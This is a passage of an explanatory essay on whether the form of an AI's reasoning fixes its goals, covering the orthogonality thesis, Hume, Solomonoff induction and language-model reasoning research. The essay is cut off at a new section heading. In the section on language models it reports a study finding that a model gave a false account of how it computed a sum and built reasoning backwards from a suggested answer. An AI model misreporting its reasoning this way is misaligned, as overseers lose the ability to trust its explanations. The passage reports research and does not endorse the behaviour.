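# Whether the Form of an AI System's Reasoning Determines Its Goals

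## The question and the ideas it rests on

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on the world has to reason, which means working out what is true and what each possible action would lead to. It also has to rank the results, since otherwise it would have no grounds for choosing one action over another, and the ranking expresses a goal. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether reasoning well leads a mind toward some goals and away from others. AI researchers have taken up the same question, with more at stake. If the way a system reasons determines its goals, its builders could infer those goals from its design, or perhaps trust a sufficiently intelligent machine to arrive at decent goals unaided. If not, they have to get the goals right separately.

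Two programs could have identical code except for the one line that scores plans. Both have the same information about metallurgy, medicine and supply chains. Both form hypotheses, check them against data, predict the outcome of each of several thousand plans, and carry out the plan with the highest score. If one program scores plans by the number of paperclips in existence and the other by the number of people who stay free of disease, the first will order steel wire and the second will order vaccine.

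Nothing in the reasoning they share seems to rule out either goal. But the example makes this conclusion easy to reach by assuming a design in which the goal is on its own line of code, so a programmer can change it without changing anything else. Human brains and typical neural networks have no such line, so it is much less obvious whether the conclusion holds for them.

### The orthogonality thesis

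The best-known defence of the idea that reasoning does not determine goals is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a logically possible agent.

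An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. For the second program above, preventing disease is the final goal and ordering vaccine is an instrumental one. The thesis concerns only final goals, since instrumental goals do depend on reasoning. If the program learns that the vaccine is useless, it stops ordering it. Agents with different final goals can also share instrumental goals, because money, equipment and continued operation would help with both making paperclips and preventing disease.

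Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", a deliberately minimal definition. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argues that such a preference is irrational. The thesis requires only that the man could still be superb at getting what he prefers, so Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit is right.

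One might object that this settles the argument by definition, and that an agent bent on making paperclips is not intelligent in any meaningful sense. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry, that a machine able to build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy) is just as powerful whatever people call it. That seems right about the danger, but it leaves open whether, in the systems people manage to build, skill at planning tends to come with the fuller kind of intelligence that the objection has in mind.

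Bostrom grants that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states a version of the thesis about training, that successfully training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, or about anything else in particular. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that such a complete separation of intelligence from values is unrealistic, because the two evolved together in living things.

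### Hume on motives and on "ought"

Bostrom compares his thesis with the views of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume made two claims that people often confuse, one about what causes action and the other about which conclusions follow from which premises.

Hume made the claim about action in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act, taking each form of reasoning in turn. Demonstrative reasoning, such as arithmetic, deals with relations between ideas. A merchant who adds up his accounts acts on the total only because he wants to pay his debts. Probable reasoning draws on experience to find causes and effects. Someone can use it to learn that an action will bring pleasure or pain, but the discovery would not move her to act if she were indifferent to both.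 Hume recognised no other form of reasoning, so he concluded that reason is the "slave of the passions". He therefore held that someone who would rather see the whole world end than suffer a scratched finger need not be reasoning badly.

He accepted that reasoning can change desires. He thought a passion could be unreasonable when it depends on a false belief about what exists or when it leads someone to choose means that will not work. If a man longs for a fruit and is then convinced that it tastes foul, he stops longing for it. In current vocabulary, the man has lost an instrumental desire but still has the wish that gave rise to it, which was for something pleasant to eat.

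Philosophers now usually describe the underlying contrast as one between belief and desire. According to the PhilPapers summary *desire and motivation*, a belief functions to match the world, whereas a desire functions to make the world match it. The Humean theory of motivation is, roughly, that no one acts without a desire. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* fits the disease program. The belief that an antibiotic cures an infection moves a patient to take it if she believes she is infected and either desires to be cured or judges that she ought to treat the infection. Some of Hume's opponents think such a judgment can move a person by itself, without a separate desire.

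Hume's other claim is about inference. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he remarked that writers on morals state what is and is not the case, then without warning start stating what ought to be. The "ought" expresses a new relation, and he asked how anyone could deduce it from statements that do not contain it. "It is sunny" does not yield "I ought to go outside" without a further premise, such as "it is better to be in the sun". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, scholars still disagree about what Hume meant the passage to establish. On one common reading, no set of purely factual premises supports a moral conclusion.

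Yudkowsky needs something weaker than that. In the Arbital entry he asks only for a body of factual questions that an agent can answer without consulting any "ought", such as how many paperclips a policy would produce, or which policy would produce a great many. An agent that only answered such questions and carried out the winning policy would never have to take a view on what is good. He half concedes a gap in this argument. No real reasoner can think about everything, so it has to choose which questions to spend time on, and that choice already involves some ordering of what matters. He replies that a paperclip maximizer has good instrumental reasons to do physics and chemistry, since knowledge of both leads to more paperclips. This covers most useful science. It is less clear that it covers everything a curious mind would come across, though Yudkowsky would answer that if curiosity helps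 make paperclips, the maximizer can see that too.

He also tests his own side's arguments by asking whether they would equally prove that a brilliant mind could believe 2 + 2 = 5. The appeal to the variety of possible minds fails that test, or at least shows very little. The argument about usefulness does better, because an agent that makes arithmetic errors will plan worse, while an agent with strange preferences and correct arithmetic can plan as well as anyone.

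If Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own, Bostrom thinks the thesis could still survive in three ways. First, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override the motivation from such beliefs. Second, it might reach any level of intelligence without acquiring beliefs of that kind. Third, it might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, yet its makers could still give it any goal. I think the second would be the most important defense if people didn't contest it. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* replies to opponents who think intelligence and the ability to reason morally depend on each other, and to those who think there are objective moral truths that move anyone who grasps them to act.

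### Narrower versions

A year after Bostrom's paper, Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* conceded that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", before defending it. Armstrong excludes two kinds of goal. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. An agent might start out brilliant with that goal, but it would not stay brilliant, and it is hard to see how it would have become so. The second kind is too complex to use. An agent would achieve little if writing its goal down took five planets' worth of material, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what the goal was.

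With those set aside, Armstrong claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He does not try to show that an agent's goal could change freely while its intelligence stayed the same, or the reverse. He says his arguments make the claim more likely for agents that humans could actually build, but do not prove it, so for them he tries to prove only the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains the goal extremely little.

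Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it, from a strong form. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to understand its own workings, because pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. To show which goals are tractable, he imagines aliens who offer people enormous wealth for achieving them. People could make paperclips for pay without any special intellectual difficulty, but no payment would help them make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. The strong form would be false if, say, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if a mental defect hid the pointlessness of wanting them, and that defect also made it worse at planning than a human paid by the aliens.

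Yudkowsky put his confidence in orthogonality at 99%. In the comments on the same entry, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, called that figure far too high. He thought that if orthogonality failed, it would more likely fail for human values than for paperclips, which would be bad news.

All of these are claims that some agent exists for each goal, which doesn't imply that every architecture can hold every goal. Yudkowsky's own example of a limited architecture is AIXI-tl, a computable relative of a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. As formulated, its goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would not be easy to rework it to pursue the creation of large diamonds in the world. This is not a counterexample to orthogonality, because a different design might be able to pursue that goal.

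The orthogonality thesis also does not cover how an agent reasons. Bostrom's axis measures how intelligent the agent is, and Armstrong explicitly considers only whether it achieves its goals, whatever its internal process. The thesis could therefore be true even if each way of reasoning were compatible with only a narrow range of goals, as long as those ranges together included every goal.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

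Logicians usually recognise three main forms of inference. Charles Sanders Peirce showed how they differ in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), using three statements about a bag of beans: all the beans in this bag are white; these beans came from this bag; these beans are white.

- Deduction goes from the first two statements to the last. If the premises are true, the conclusion has to be.
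- Induction starts with a handful of beans from the bag, finds them white, and concludes that all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction, which Peirce called hypothesis, starts with white beans lying on a table and a bag known to hold only white beans, and concludes that the beans came from the bag.

Induction and abduction both go beyond what their premises guarantee. Igor Douven writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) that induction relies only on observed frequencies, whereas in abduction we choose a hypothesis because it would best explain the evidence. New information can undermine both kinds of conclusion. If we learn that someone has just emptied a different bag of white beans onto the table, the guess that the beans there came from the first bag is no longer a good one.

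These kinds of inference work the same way whatever the beans are for. The disease program might infer that a contaminated well explains a cluster of fevers, and the paperclip program might infer that a worn bearing explains a run of bent clips. Both inferences have the same logical form, meaning the same kind of step from premises to conclusion, whatever the subject. Deduction can even handle goals directly. "Close the well" follows from "prevent as many cases as possible" and "closing the well would prevent the most", but the goal was already in the premises. Abduction is a little less straightforward, because calling an explanation the best requires standards such as simplicity and fit with established theory, which Douven notes philosophers do not understand especially well. These standards rank hypotheses rather than outcomes, so they are not goals in the relevant sense, but they do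 mean that a reasoner needs some preferences before it can reach its first conclusion.

A reasoning system's architecture, as distinct from the form of its inferences, is the set of its parts and the connections between them. A schoolchild and a theorem-proving program can make the same deduction even though their architectures have almost nothing in common, and one architecture may be able to perform all three forms of inference. Where a system keeps its goal, if anywhere in particular, and what the goal can refer to are facts about its architecture. AIXI-tl is restricted to sensory goals by how its designers defined its reward, not by its use of induction.

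### Three things "determine" could mean

The claim that reasoning determines goals may mean that reasoning *fixes* them, so that any two systems that reason in the same way must end up with the same final goal. Armstrong cites an argument along these lines from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being or else contradict itself. A. Kornai proposed this as a starting point for AI morality. If Gewirth is right, and if seeing the contradiction is enough to change what an agent does, deduction alone would determine much of what it pursues. Hume had already objected to the step from seeing to doing: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". He wanted proof that the connection holds in every rational mind, however different from ours. Two working systems with the same reasoning and different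 final goals would refute the claim that reasoning fixes goals.

A weaker claim is that the form of a system's reasoning *limits* its goals, so a system of a given kind can have many goals but not all. Armstrong's exclusions are limits of this sort for any intelligent agent, and AIXI-tl shows how an architecture can impose much tighter ones. Christiano gave some credence to the idea that only certain goals, perhaps only ones about sense data, could last in a powerful system that examines and revises itself. The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that an agent with a complex goal must use reasoning to work out what the goal means, which could also narrow the range of goals it can have. The paperclip and disease programs can't settle whether such limits exist, since both goals might fall within them.

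The claim may instead be that some ways of reasoning make certain goals more likely. The orthogonality thesis is easy to misread as ruling this out. The essay *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* distinguishes the claim that "very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible" from the claim that "high intelligence is almost equally likely to go with any motivation", and points out that Armstrong meant the first although his wording suggests the second. Bostrom does not believe that all goals are equally likely. He wrote that an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay would be easier to build than one with human-like values, which is a guess about how development would go. Yudkowsky rejects the extreme case, in which almost every method humans could feasibly use produces a system that behaves as if it had the same goal. But a much weaker tendency toward certain goals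 would still matter to anyone training a system, and a proof that paperclip maximizers are possible would not show how strong that tendency is or which goals it favors. Finding that out requires studying the systems people train and what the training rewards.

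## Whether machines reason by formal logic or more as scientists do

The founders of AI thought a machine should reason by storing what it knows as sentences in a formal language and deducing new sentences, and eventually actions, from them. Critics called supporters of this view logicists. The main rival view is that a machine should reason more as a scientist does, by comparing hypotheses with evidence.

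### Knowledge as sentences, action by proof

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, set out the logicist programme in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), a paper he had presented the previous year. A progress report by McCarthy and Minsky describes his proposed program, the advice taker, as one that people could instruct in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A user would tell it a fact about airports, for example, instead of writing a routine for getting to one, and the program would work out what the fact implied.

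McCarthy's example is a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program has premises stating that the desk and the car are at home, that the home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk within the home and drive within the county. It derives that walking to the car and then driving would get the man to the airport. Under another rule, someone who wants a result should do the first action in a sequence that would achieve it. The program therefore derives an instruction to walk from the desk to the car, and it carries out any instruction it derives.

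The goal in this design is one more sentence, which a programmer can change as easily as the scoring line in the paperclip and disease programs. But the rule that gets from what the man wants to what he does is also a premise, and a weak one. In the discussion after the talk, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the conclusion couldn't follow by any sound deduction, because a taxi might be cheaper, or the man might do better to cancel his flight. The conclusion does follow if the rule has no exceptions. But nobody would accept the rule without exceptions, and listing them all in advance looks hopeless.

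Logicists worked on problems like this for decades. Their approach was attractive because people can read the facts in a logic-based system, correct them one sentence at a time, and use the same fact for many purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), work in McCarthy's spirit has continued, but most of it has become part of knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts in a form that programs can use.

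### McDermott's change of mind

Drew McDermott had been a logicist before he wrote *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). Logicists hoped to write down what people know before deciding how a program would use it. McDermott argued that this approach makes sense only if a large share of thinking is deduction, which he no longer believed. One of his examples was inferring the cause of an empty soda cup. This is abduction, and adding more knowledge about cups would not make it a proof.

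Logicists had tried to cover such cases with non-monotonic logics, in which a program can draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it when it learns more. Steve Hanks and McDermott showed a problem with these logics using a simple story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. By default, things stay as they are. People conclude that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. But the formalism also allowed a version in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Each version contains exactly one departure from the default, so the logic gave no reason to prefer the sensible one.

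McCarthy replied in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), written before McDermott's paper appeared in print. He agreed that the soda-cup inference includes something besides deduction, but said deduction was an essential part of it. His group had already produced two formalisms for the Fred example that gave earlier events priority, so they settled that the gun stayed loaded before dealing with the shot. He called logic "the only game in town", and bet that anyone who devised a rival that could express common sense in a communicable form would reintroduce most of logic.

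His bet has not gone well. Language models hold a great deal of common-sense knowledge and express it in ordinary English, though nobody built a logic into them. They may have picked up most of logic from their training text, as a defender could say, but then they learned it by some method other than logic.

Another point in McCarthy's notes has lasted better. Once someone has a model of a situation, working out whether a plan will succeed in it is much like proving a theorem. Setting up the model, and becoming convinced that it matches the world closely enough for the purpose, also takes other kinds of reasoning.

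### Why a program's being formal doesn't make it deductive

In section 18.1 of *The Society of Mind* (1986), "Must Machines Be Logical?", Marvin Minsky argued that a computer isn't limited to deduction just because it follows exact rules at every step. He held that rule-following parts can make up a machine whose thinking is not logical at all, and that logic is only a small part of the many useful ways people chain ideas together.

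Suppose a program examines fifty beans from a bag, finds them all white, and prints "all the beans in this bag are white". Someone with the code and the fifty observations can deduce that the program will print that sentence, but not that the sentence is true, since the fifty-first bean may be black. The program's own inference, from the fifty beans to the whole bag, is an induction.

In 1983 Pentland and Fischler, two researchers at SRI International, had made a related argument in *A More Rational View of Logic*. They were responding to Nils Nilsson, then president of the main American AI society, who wanted to put logic-like languages at the centre of the field. They granted that logic can describe any process that anyone can specify exactly, but pointed out that Turing machines and Bayesian decision theory can do the same, and that each of the three can describe the others. One could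 also describe a human population in the language of quantum mechanics, but nobody does, because the description would be far too complicated and would not represent the people as people.

Pentland and Fischler gave the example of two hikers of very different weights who want to divide their baggage fairly. A split in proportion to body weight would be fair, but the more lopsided the split, the more awkward the bigger load becomes. The best ratio solves a sixth-degree equation whose solutions have no neat formula. They claimed that a theorem prover working from the axioms of algebra would get no answer, whereas a program that guesses a ratio, measures the error and adjusts the guess would soon get a good one. Guessing works because similar ratios give loads that feel much the same, a fact about baggage that the equation's symbols don't express.

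This is a little unfair to the logicists, who could write the method of successive guesses in logic and prove that it converges. Pentland and Fischler's answer was that if a separate procedure solves the whole problem, it is odd to credit the logic with the reasoning.

### What to believe when beliefs conflict

The philosopher Gilbert Harman had a more general objection, which applies to people as much as to machines. In *Change in View*, Harman (1986) identified the principles of reasoning with principles for revising beliefs and intentions, and denied that these are principles of logic. He had already made the argument in *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984), using the logical rule of modus ponens, which takes "p" and "if p then q" to "q". He observed that the rule has no exceptions but is not about belief. It does not imply that someone who believes the two premises should go on to believe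 the conclusion. If the conclusion is absurd, the person should give up a premise instead.

A program for tracing disease might hold that everyone with a certain fever drank from the north well and that Ana, whose blood test was positive, has the fever. It follows that Ana drank from the well. Then the program receives travel records showing that Ana reached town this morning and has not been near the well. The general claim, the diagnosis and the records can't all be true, but logic alone does not determine which is false. There may be a second source of infection, Ana may have some other illness, or a clerk may have entered the wrong date. To choose between these explanations, the program needs information such as how often the blood test gives a false positive and how often clerks make mistakes. If the test is wrong once in twenty times and the records once in a thousand, the program should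 doubt the diagnosis more than the records.

Formal theories of belief change also leave open which beliefs to give up. The best-known theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, defines revision as adding a new sentence and removing others if consistency requires it. There is usually more than one way to do this, so the theory relies on a ranking of which beliefs to protect, and that ranking does not come from logic.

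Harman also thought that a person who finds a contradiction in their beliefs and has no time to resolve it should sometimes live with it and avoid drawing conclusions from it. Under a rule of classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement. Steinberger (2016), in *Explosion and the normativity of logic*, considers an argument that logic should drop this rule because people do hold inconsistent beliefs and plainly should not believe everything. If Harman is right, logic need not drop the rule for this reason, because the rule can be correct about implication without being advice about what to believe.

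Even consistent beliefs have far more consequences than anyone should bother to draw. *Consequence and normative guidance* (Steinberger, 2017) gives the example that "Vienna is the capital of Austria" entails "either Vienna is the capital of Austria or Stalin was a lizard." The paper also describes a woman who has written a careful book about aardvarks. She believes each claim in it but also believes, sensibly, that the book contains a mistake somewhere. These beliefs can't all be true, yet it is hard to see which one she should give up. If the book makes a thousand independent claims, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 percent.

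Philosophers have tried to repair the connection between logic and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* notes that one could reject Harman's narrow idea of logic or his idea of what a theory of reasoning is for. Steinberger accepts both and argues that a suitable "bridge principle" can still link facts about implication to norms about belief. A modest bridge principle would forbid believing the premises of a valid argument while rejecting its conclusion. That seems right in most cases, although the aardvark author is a problem for it. Under this principle, the disease program would have to change something, but the principle wouldn't determine whether it should doubt the test or the clerk.

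Harman thought people should look for the best overall account of things while changing their beliefs as little as they can. His three considerations were keeping existing beliefs, making them more coherent and explanatory, and satisfying one's desires, though he set the last aside in the 1984 paper. The computer scientist Jon Doyle took the role of desires further in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), a commentary on McDermott. It treats reasoning as something an agent does, so that each inference is an action with benefits and drawbacks. Doyle wrote that two agents who start with identical beliefs could turn out "competent or comatose", depending on what motivates them.

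An agent's goals therefore affect which conclusions it reaches, at least by affecting which ones it tries to reach. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he granted that a reasoner has to choose its questions. But Doyle describes goals influencing reasoning, and he gives no reason to think that an agent who reasons well will acquire one goal rather than another.

### Solomonoff induction

If deduction can't choose between hypotheses that all fit the evidence, a reasoner needs another way to choose. Ray Solomonoff proposed a complete mathematical answer in the 1960s. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes it as combining probability theory with two old maxims: Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations, and Occam's razor, which favours simple ones.

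The method treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a sequence of data. It keeps every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and it gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) = x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $x$ is the data so far, $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, the sum runs over programs $p$ that make $U$ print something beginning with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. The number $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance of producing $p$ by flipping a fair coin for each bit. These weights are the prior, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before it sees the evidence.

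Suppose the data are 0101010101. One program prints "01" forever and takes 12 bits to write. Another prints "01" five times and then prints only ones, and takes 17 bits because it has to specify where the pattern stops. (The lengths are made up, but the second program would be longer in any ordinary language.) Both fit the data. The first gets a weight of $2^{-12}$ and the second $2^{-17}$, which is 32 times smaller. If these were the only two hypotheses, the method would give a probability of 32/33, or about 97 percent, to the next digit being 0. If the next digit were 1 instead, the first program would be ruled out and the second would get all the weight.

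This reasoning is partly deductive, since it involves working out what each program prints and ruling out any program whose output does not match the data. But both programs match the first ten digits. The only reason to favour one is its greater weight, which comes from a preference for short programs, and the data do not establish that preference.

Solomonoff induction's predictions are guaranteed to converge rapidly on the right ones if the data come from any probability distribution that a computer could calculate. But no computer can carry it out, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually print the data and which will run forever without doing so. The weights also depend on the choice of $U$, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The difference is never more than the length of a translator between the two languages, so it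 matters less as the data accumulate. Harman doubted that finite creatures could reason by probabilities except in special cases, because the calculations grow exponentially with the number of questions. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers.

Solomonoff's formula for prediction has terms for data and programs but none for goals. Given the same data, it would produce the same probabilities whether a doctor or a poisoner was using it. Hutter had to add rewards to the formula to get AIXI, his model of an ideal agent.

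### Popper, Deutsch and the Bayesian reply

Karl Popper thought that scientists guess at theories and then try to prove them wrong, and that nobody derives a theory from observations. A black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but another white swan does not prove it or, in Popper's view, even make it more probable. The physicist David Deutsch has extended this account, with more emphasis on explanation. He thinks that people can create explanations of anything, and that nobody will build a machine with the same ability without first understanding how people do it.

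Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy*, apply these ideas to machine learning. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which nearly all the dogs are on grass. It may treat a green background as evidence of a dog. A medical system might likewise learn that an advanced scanner is a sign of disease, because the hospitals that supplied the positive cases had the best scanners. In both cases the system has generalised from examples without an explanation of why the pattern should hold.

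A Bayesian, who treats learning as updating probabilities in the light of evidence, can accept the examples but reject the diagnosis. By Bayes' theorem, an observation makes a hypothesis more probable if the hypothesis made that observation more likely than its rivals did. Suppose someone gives equal odds to two hypotheses, that all swans are white and that 90 percent are, and then sees twenty white swans picked at random. The first hypothesis made this certain, and the second gave it a probability of about 12 percent, so the first now has a probability of about 89 percent. One black swan would reduce that to zero, which makes Popper's refutation the extreme case of a rule that also covers weaker evidence.

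Velthoven and Marcus repeat an objection to this from the podcaster Brett Hall. "All swans are white" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't white isn't a swan", so seeing a red pen should also confirm that all swans are white. Bayesians usually accept this conclusion but point out that the support is tiny, because there are far more non-white things than swans and hardly anyone expected the pen to be a swan. As for the grass, a Bayesian would say that the photographs gave no way to tell "dog" from "green", and that photographing some dogs indoors would fix this.

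Popper also argued that a universal law covers infinitely many cases and so must start with a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise. Solomonoff's weights avoid this problem because every program has a finite length and therefore a weight above zero. But this approach includes every possible hypothesis from the start, which a real reasoner can't do. A real reasoner has to come up with a few hypotheses worth testing, and Bayes' theorem doesn't help it do that. Popper and Deutsch seem to be right that something is missing from the Bayesian account, even if they are wrong that evidence never supports a theory.

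It is much less clear that machines lack the missing part. Velthoven and Marcus wrote in 2024 that AI can't formulate new scientific theories and that people have to remain at the "creative steering wheel". In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. This is a fairly literal case of conjecture and criticism. Deutsch could reply that people chose the problem and wrote the test, and that a faster algorithm is not an explanation. Those are fair points about AlphaEvolve, but they don't establish that a machine of this kind can't produce new knowledge.

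### What language models do

Language models began as predictors of text, which puts them closer to Solomonoff than to McCarthy, but experiments can test whether they have nevertheless learned to deduce. A system that deduces should do equally well when a problem's subject matter changes but its logical form stays the same. In 2024, language models often did not. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), rewrote school arithmetic problems with new names and numbers and found that accuracy fell, and that it fell much further when they added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

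Results like these led many researchers to compare language models with what psychologists call System 1, quick thinking that relies on rules of thumb, as opposed to the slow and explicit thinking of System 2. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, defends the comparison on theoretical grounds. She argues that neural networks match System 1, that symbolic programs match System 2, and that intelligent behaviour requires both.

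Newer models have mostly overcome the failures that prompted the comparison. Developers trained them to write out long passages of working before answering and rewarded correct answers. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without help from a symbolic program. Models have since moved on to research mathematics. Thinking may still need a slow, explicit component, but these results suggest that it need not be a separate symbolic system. A network that makes quick inferences can write each one down, read it back and continue from there.

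The models of early 2025 were still weak at long calculations. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested them on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time. The shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each added disc and takes 1,023 moves for ten. The models did well with a few discs but failed almost completely with more, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. Critics pointed out that some of the study's other puzzles had no solution and that the longest answers would not fit within the models' output limits. A person would probably also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, and a model that can run code can solve the puzzle by writing a short program.

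Scores can't show how a model gets its answers, so some researchers have examined models' internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity representing Texas that helped produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered Sacramento. So the model had combined two facts, much as a person would in a short deduction. But they also found that a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which looks more like association, was operating at the same time.

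To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one path, worked out along another that the last digit had to be 5, and combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. When the researchers gave it a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a suggested answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion and chose intermediate steps that would lead there. Its written working then looked like a deduction, even though it had started from the conclusion. Readers therefore can't rely on the form of what a model writes to learn how it reasons.

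There is also evidence that language models do something like weighing hypotheses. If a prompt contains "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:", a model will usually continue with "maison", although nobody has told it to translate into French. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), proposed that the model treats the examples as evidence about which task it is facing. In symbols,

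$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The last factor is the probability of each task after the model has seen the examples, and a few examples are often enough to put most of the probability on one task. The model doesn't need to perform this calculation explicitly, because anything that predicts text from many different tasks well enough will behave roughly as if it did.

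How closely models approximate Bayesian reasoning depends on the model and the test. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether models' predictions stayed steady on average as the models generated more data of their own, as an exact Bayesian's would, and found that they often drifted. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found a better fit in small networks trained from scratch. These networks either memorised their training tasks or learned a general method, and the researchers could predict which by balancing how well each strategy fitted the data against how complex it was, a much simpler form of Solomonoff's trade-off.

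In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested models on a task closer to everyday use, recommending flights to a simulated customer over five rounds. The models had to learn from each choice whether the customer cared more about, for example, price or the number of stops. Off-the-shelf models improved little after the first round. After the researchers trained them to imitate the guesses of a Bayesian program, they did much better, and the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping. So Bayesian updating seems to be a skill that networks can have to different degrees and improve with training, rather than something the architecture guarantees.

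Language models are best described as reasoning by a mixture of methods learned in training. The same network can follow a chain of facts, jump to a familiar answer, infer a task from three examples, and present a guess as a proof. Knowing that a system is a language model therefore doesn't help much in predicting which form of reasoning it will use on a given question, and helps even less in predicting its goals, which it learns in the same training.

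### Guessing proofs and checking them

Some of the most successful AI systems for mathematics use separate parts for guessing and deduction. They include a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language in which people can write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a small program to check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a language model might propose writing the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). Lean accepts this because the algebra is right. If the model proposed 2mn as the sum, Lean would return an error. In a longer proof, the model suggests a step, Lean shows what remains to be proved, and the model continues from there, returning to an earlier step when it gets stuck.

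Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way. Its developers used a language model to translate about a million mathematical problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove them, and was rewarded when Lean confirmed that it had succeeded. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, although people had to translate the problems into Lean first and it took up to three days to solve them. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle system together produced a Lean proof that settled problem 728 on a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

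The finished proofs are strictly deductive, but the search for them isn't, because at each point there are countless valid steps and almost all of them are useless, as Harman and Doyle said of inference in general. The model learns in training to predict which steps are promising. If it predicts poorly, the system wastes time but doesn't prove anything false, because Lean rejects invalid steps.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. In late 2025 Aristotle correctly proved problem 124 on the same list exactly as the list stated it, but mathematicians then noticed that this version was easier than one Erdős and his co-authors had posed in an earlier paper. Finding the mismatch took people who knew that paper and what Erdős and his co-authors had wanted to know. McCarthy had said that this part of the work would need more than deduction.

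## Agents whose goal is supplied from outside the reasoning

Lean checks a proof of whatever statement someone gives it. If a robot uses a theorem prover to choose its actions, the statement it tries to prove can describe a goal. To test whether the robot's reasoning determines its goal, a researcher can change the statement, keep the axioms and the prover the same, and see whether the robot pursues the new goal as competently as the old one. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, allows a similar test, although it weighs hypotheses instead of proving theorems.

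### Planning by proof

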